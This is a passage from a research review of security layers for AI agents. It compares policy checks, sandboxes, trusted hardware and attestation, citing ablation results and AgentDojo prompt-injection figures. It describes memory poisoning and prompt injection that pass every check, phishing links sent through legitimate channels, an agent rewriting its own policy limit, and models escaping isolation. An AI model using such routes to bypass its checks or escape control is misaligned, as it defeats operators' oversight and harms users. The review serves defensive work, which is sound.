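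## Which layer stops which attack, and whether both are needed

Omega and KNOX put a policy check inside protected hardware, but their attack tests did not measure how much protection the hardware added. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) tested what policy rules, credentials and attestation reports each contribute by sending the same requests through several versions of a system, adding or removing one check at a time.

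The study simulated hardware isolation instead of using a TEE. The isolation step was ordinary code that ran in the same process as the rest of the system, with no memory boundary between them. Software generated the attestation reports using a secret key, and the threat model excluded a hostile host. The study can show whether checking an attestation report catches requests that other checks miss, but not whether real hardware would withstand an attack by its administrator.

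### Adding one check at a time

In this design the agent only proposes actions. A separate control program runs a request *x* only if four conditions hold:

Execute(x) ⟺ A(x) ∧ P(x) ∧ V(x) ∧ (R(x) ≤ τ)

- *A* holds if the request carries a credential with a valid signature.
- *P* holds if the request satisfies four fixed rules. The user's role must permit the tool, only administrators may use restricted data, the data must belong to the user's own organization (the "tenant"), and a delegated request needs a trust score of at least 0.65.
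- *V* holds if the program that would carry out the action presents an attestation report with the expected measurement.
- *R* is a risk score from 0 to 100, and τ is the highest score allowed, set to 75 in the main test.

A generator produced 2,000 synthetic requests. Of these, 1,093 were attacks of eight kinds, 555 were harmless requests that should have been approved, and the rest broke an access rule without malicious intent. The team repeated the test on nine more sets from the same generator, and the table gives averages over all ten.

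| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 70.5% | 0% |
| The same, with the tenant rule | 74.3% | 0% |
| Full policy and risk limit | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| Policy and credential check | 77.5% | 4.3% |
| Policy and attestation check | 77.5% | 4.3% |
| Policy and both checks | 77.5% | 4.3% |

The policy layer blocked 6.2 percentage points more attacks than role-based access control, but most of that gain came from the tenant rule, which an ordinary access-control list can enforce. Compared with a list that already had the rule, the policy layer blocked 2.3 points more (the rounded averages in the table differ by 2.4), or 256 more attacks across the ten sets. The trust rule alone caught 165 of these, the risk limit alone caught 78, and both caught the other 13.

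Credential checks and attestation checks each added a further 0.8 points, and using both added no more than using one. This happened because the generator produced bad credentials only in requests from programs with altered code, so either check was enough to reject those requests. The result therefore doesn't show that one of the checks is redundant.

Ali and colleagues then generated the two failures independently. Over ten sets, 92 of these requests passed the policy. The credential check caught 61, the attestation check caught 58, and the two together caught all 92, so 34 requests had only a bad credential, 31 had only altered code, and 27 had both. Each check therefore caught failures that the other missed. The generator assigned these combinations with equal probability, so the counts don't measure how common each failure is in practice.

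The credential check would not stop someone with a stolen signing key, who could produce valid credentials. It would also accept an exact copy of an earlier request, because the prototype keeps no record of the credentials it has already accepted.

### Attacks that passed every check

Memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the agent's memory, succeeded in 57.9% of cases in the main set even with every check on. Requests that exploited conflicts between rules succeeded in 48.1% of cases, and prompt injection in 46.6%. The credential and attestation checks stopped none of these attacks.

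The attacks got through because each one asked for a permitted tool, at a permitted level of sensitivity, within the user's own organization. Only the risk score could give them away:

R = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 20 × (1 − trust)

Suppose a poisoned memory leads to a request with a prompt risk of 95, user and compliance risks of 60 each, and a trust score of 0.7. The total is 66.25, so a limit of 75 would allow the request and a limit of 60 would block it. But in the main set, lowering the limit from 75 to 60 refused 77 more legitimate requests while blocking 92 more attacks. At a limit of 25, the system blocked 99.9% of attacks and refused 90% of legitimate requests.

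These percentages depend on the generator as much as on the defenses. Ali and colleagues designed the attacks, the baseline and the policy, and they assigned user risk at random, so the 57.9% does not estimate how often memory poisoning works against real agents. The finding more likely to hold in other settings is that a check based on a request's attributes cannot detect an attack whose attributes all look normal.

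A second test used AgentDojo, whose tasks and attacks came from another team. Ali and colleagues replayed the benchmark's reference calls instead of running a live model. The control program checked that the destination of a message, payment or booking appeared in the user's request or the organization's directory, and that the request contained a matching word for risky actions such as deletions. Of 588 attacks that required a call with an outside effect, these two rules blocked 523 (88.9%). They allowed every reference call in 91 of 97 normal tasks.

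The replay could not score another 361 combinations of task and attack, mostly because the benchmark has no reference calls for them. It counted an attack as blocked if the rules refused at least one of its calls, although a live agent might reach the same goal another way. A live agent might also fail a normal task for reasons other than a refused call.

The rules blocked over 99% of the attacks in the workplace and banking tasks, but only 75.0% in Slack and 65.8% in travel. In one Slack attack, the agent sends a phishing link to a real colleague, so the destination is legitimate and only the content is harmful. Five of the six normal tasks that the rules obstructed involved inviting someone whose address the agent had read on a web page, so the rule that stops attackers' addresses stopped these too.

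### Ten risks and four layers

The next table extends the comparison to sandboxes and real TEEs. "Measured" means an experiment showed the layer succeeding or failing, and "argued" means the entry follows from the layer's design or stated assumptions. The TEE column covers only memory isolation, and the attestation column covers checking the signed report.

| Risk | Policy check | Sandbox | TEE | Attestation |
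|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden call | Stops it (measured) | Stops it if it needs a blocked file or connection (measured) | No help (argued) | No help (argued) |
| Harmful but permitted call | No help (measured) | No help if the call uses a permitted route (measured) | No help (argued) | No help (measured, simulated TEE) |
| Missing rule | No help (measured) | Stops only what its own limits cover (argued) | No help (argued) | No help (argued) |
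| Effect inside a tool | Misses many (measured) | Stops those it covers (measured) | No help (argued) | No help (argued) |
| Altered checker | No help (argued) | Keeps the agent out, but not the host (argued) | Keeps host software out (argued) | Reveals a replaced program (measured) |
| Host reading memory | No help (argued) | No help (argued) | Stops direct reading, but side channels remain (argued) | Shows that protection is on (argued) |
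| Forged credential | Stops it if the request also breaks a rule (measured) | No help (argued) | No help (argued) | Stops it if the sender's code has also changed (measured, simulated TEE) |
| Stolen key | Stops its use if the request breaks a rule (argued) | Can keep the key from the agent (argued) | Hinders theft, but researchers have extracted keys (measured) | Fails if the stolen key signs attestations (measured) |
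| Dishonest external service | Stops a forbidden call that results (argued) | Blocks unapproved services only (argued) | No help (argued) | Can identify the service's code, but not check its data (argued) |
| Physical access | No help (argued) | No help (argued) | Fails against memory interposers (measured) | Can accept forged reports (measured) |

No column covers a harmful call that the policy permits. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) explicitly excludes such calls from its guarantee. Giving the checker more information sometimes helps. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies violations that depend on facts the model does not see, such as the sensitivity of a file with a harmless name in a shared folder. It recommends a separate checker with access to the organization's own records. Asking the user to confirm helps less, because the user may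 not know that the file is sensitive either. Once the checker has that fact and a rule that uses it, the policy forbids the call and the checker can stop it.

These four layers are not a complete list, as the entry for a forged credential shows. A signature check belongs to none of them, yet it rejected every forged or transferred credential in the synthetic test. Approvals need signature checks too. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), one agent reads a fabricated approval in a document from a compromised source. The agent that carries out actions ignores such claims unless it receives a signed, single-use token for that task and a separate policy check also permits the action. In the main tests, this policy matched the correct answer for each task, so the paper notes that a 0% rate of unsafe actions shows only that the system enforced the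 policy it was given.

A checker can be altered without an attacker. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) used language models to judge agents' actions and requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges. The service answered 50 of 112 batches with Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and in 36 of those batches the only sign was a response field that named the model. Attestation that covered the model could reveal such a substitution without relying on the provider to name the model honestly.

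The physical-access entries are unlikely to change soon. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for processors with stronger memory encryption.

### The argument for combining a check with protected hardware

The case for using both layers applies when the goal is to keep any action the policy forbids from taking effect, even if an attacker can write text that the agent reads and also controls the host.

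Strong evidence shows that the model may propose a forbidden action. Unguarded agents broke written rules in several of the benchmarks described earlier, with and without an attacker. A TEE does not correct the model, so the system needs a check on what the model proposes.

That check constrains the agent only if every effect passes through it. Ali and colleagues assume this is the case. In their design, the agent holds no credentials for its tools, and the control program attaches them after approval, so a call that bypasses the program cannot succeed. But a script inside a tool can bypass the check if it has its own credentials or network connection, which is why KNOX needed a sandbox as well as a monitor. A TEE would not have stopped such a script, because the script would run inside the protected area along with everything else.

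The check must also run unaltered, as most work on policy checkers assumes. Sistla and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker may know Tether's whole policy but cannot change the policy or the monitor. This assumption can fail even on an honest host. If an airline let its agent edit any file on the server, the agent could use a permitted call to change the policy's 24-hour limit to 240 hours. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* excludes policies that authorize changes to the policy itself or to the running program.

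On an ordinary server, an administrator can make the same change without the agent's help. A TEE with attestation should prevent or reveal this, but that claim rests mostly on reasoning from the hardware's design. Jin and colleagues assumed in their tests that Amazon's hypervisor could be trusted, and researchers have forged attestations on some processors.

The last premise is that isolation preserves whatever program is loaded, even a checker that contains only half of the 24-hour rule. Both teams that designed combined systems accept this. Duddu and colleagues write that running a model inside a TEE is not enough without mechanisms for compliance, and Bodea and colleagues write that confidential virtual machines do not supervise what an agent does.

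These premises show that neither layer reaches the goal alone, but not that the two together are enough, because the policy must also be correct and the facts it relies on must be true. They also don't establish that the second layer has to be a TEE. An airline that distrusts its cloud company could rent a server for the agent and run the checker on a machine in its own office, along with the only credentials that the reservation system accepts. The cloud company could still read the conversation and feed the agent false information, but it could not alter the check. The owner of the reservation system could also enforce the 24-hour rule within that system. The argument for a TEE is strongest when someone relies on the check but doesn't control the machine it has to run on.

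### How much depends on distrusting the host

If the airline owns the server and trusts everyone who administers it, the assumption that the host is hostile no longer applies. The airline still needs a policy check and a way to catch effects inside tools, but it can use ordinary operating-system isolation to keep the agent away from the checker.

Current practice partly supports this objection. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how products and academic proposals enforce their policies, and ranks enforcement by the operating system, such as the sandboxes in Claude Code, as the most reliable type. Academic proposals rarely use it as their main mechanism. At the other end of the ranking, 5 of 14 policy layers in commercial products rely mainly on the model to follow written instructions, which an injected instruction can override.

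For many companies, then, a sandbox is more urgent than a TEE. Forough and colleagues cite a test in which more than 75% of malicious shell commands succeeded on agents without runtime isolation. A TEE would not have stopped those commands, but an ordinary sandbox on a trusted machine could have stopped many of them.

Even if the administrators are trusted, an agent can become a host attacker by escaping its sandbox and taking over the operating system. The OpenAI models that got past their isolation in July 2026 show that such escapes are possible. Airlock guards against this by giving the checker its own confidential virtual machine. The protection here comes more from the separation than from the encryption, because a checker on an ordinary separate machine would also survive the escape.

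Different people may also trust the same host to different degrees. A developer who runs an agent on a private server has no reason to distrust that server, but the agent's users do, since the developer could leave out the advertised guardrail. A regulator is in a similar position with the companies it supervises. Even an honest developer may therefore need attestation to convince users or regulators that the guardrail is in place.

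*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) applies attestation to agents on a shared scientific computing cluster whose operator trusts its own machines. The defender controls the scheduler and the program that verifies reports, and the attacker starts without administrator rights. The paper argues that a valid identity is not enough, because a hijacked agent keeps its identity. It proposes "behavioral attestation", which continuously verifies that an agent's actions stay within its authorized limits. Agents' actions therefore still need to be checked when the threat model excludes a hostile host.

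Any agent with consequential tools needs a check on its actions, but whether it also needs a TEE depends on who controls the machine, who has to be convinced, and whether the check could run somewhere else.

### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Arguments for layered security often depend on the layers failing independently. If they do, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) supports using several layers because no single safety technique is reliable enough, but examines whether such techniques share ways of failing. It notes that they all depend on something fallible, such as the people who write the safety code.

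*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the safety systems of the Large Hadron Collider, shows how much a shared cause can matter. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the rates at which two barriers fail separately, and *c* the probability that one event disables both. The probability that both fail is then approximately

P = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

If a policy monitor and a sandbox each miss 1 attack in 100, and their failures are independent, 1 attack in 10,000 will get past both. But if 1 attack in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the kernel beneath them and disables both, about 11 in 10,000 will get through. Improving either layer would hardly change that figure, because the kernel flaw accounts for about 10 of those 11 attacks.

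Yang measured this effect for checks on agents' actions. The test used 560 actions that a checker should block, one set of 174 text-matching rules, and several language models as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. A judge from another company brought no clear improvement.

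Rules and judges combined much better. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, and the measured figure was 1.3%. Yang found no significant correlation between their errors but could not establish that they were independent. On another research team's set of risky commands, the failures of the rule-and-judge pairs were about midway between independent and fully shared.

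Improving one layer does not always improve the whole system. With an extra pack of rules for cloud services, the rules missed 20% fewer actions, but the pack added nothing to any combination with three judges, because the judges already caught the same cases. The rules also missed 52.9% of the actions in an area they did not target. The tests included no attackers who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

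These figures don't apply to a policy check and a TEE, which mostly guard against different attacks. Suppose 90 of every 100 attacks use misleading text and 10 come from the host. If the check misses 5% of the text attacks and the TEE misses 1% of the host attacks, 4.6 attacks in 100 succeed. Multiplying the two miss rates would give 0.05 in 100, which is far too low because each attack meets only one effective barrier. The TEE is valuable in this example, since 14.5 attacks would succeed without it, but 4.5 would still succeed even if the TEE were perfect.

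Chu similarly states, as a theorem, that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Chu's seven layers are parts of an agent's architecture, such as its memory and its tools, so the theorem does not directly concern policy checks and hardware. The synthetic test by Ali and colleagues fits the same pattern, since adding credential and attestation checks did not change the success of memory poisoning.

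Policy checks and TEEs can still share a point of failure. If the same engineer writes the rules and approves the expected measurement, one misunderstanding of the 24-hour rule affects both. Having a different person review the policy would address this more directly than another layer of hardware.

### Cost and false assurance

Combined designs also cost more and have more parts that can go wrong. Proof-of-Guardrail, for example, slowed responses and needed a larger server. The company has to maintain a list of expected measurements, reject old firmware and plan for stolen keys. A mistake in any of these tasks may leave the operator with less protection than the system appears to offer.

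Price alone is a weak objection for an agent that handles valuable transactions, since that server cost only about 18 cents more an hour. Credential checks and signed records also add little overhead. In the synthetic test, running every check and signing a record of each decision took about 0.1 milliseconds per request, although this figure excludes the model, the network and any real isolation. Jin and colleagues argue that the added trust can justify the expense where users have little other reason to believe a developer. For an internal agent on a trusted server, the same expense may bring almost no benefit.

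The risk that attestations give false assurance is harder to dismiss. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 technology managers in which 18% said their organizations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. More people will therefore receive attestations they cannot judge. Forough and colleagues warn that a report is useful only to the extent that the recipient can interpret its claims about the platform and the code. Jin and colleagues expect that most casual users will not examine a guardrail. They suggest that users ask for proof of a guardrail that researchers have tested and recommend, but users would then depend on the researchers' judgment and on someone keeping the recommendation current.

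Policy checks can mislead people in the same way. One of Yang's judges often returned "review", which passes a doubtful action to a person. The judge's miss rate was 1.4% when those answers were counted as successes and 9.8% when they were counted as misses. The lower figure is fair only if someone reads the flagged actions and stops the harmful ones before they run.
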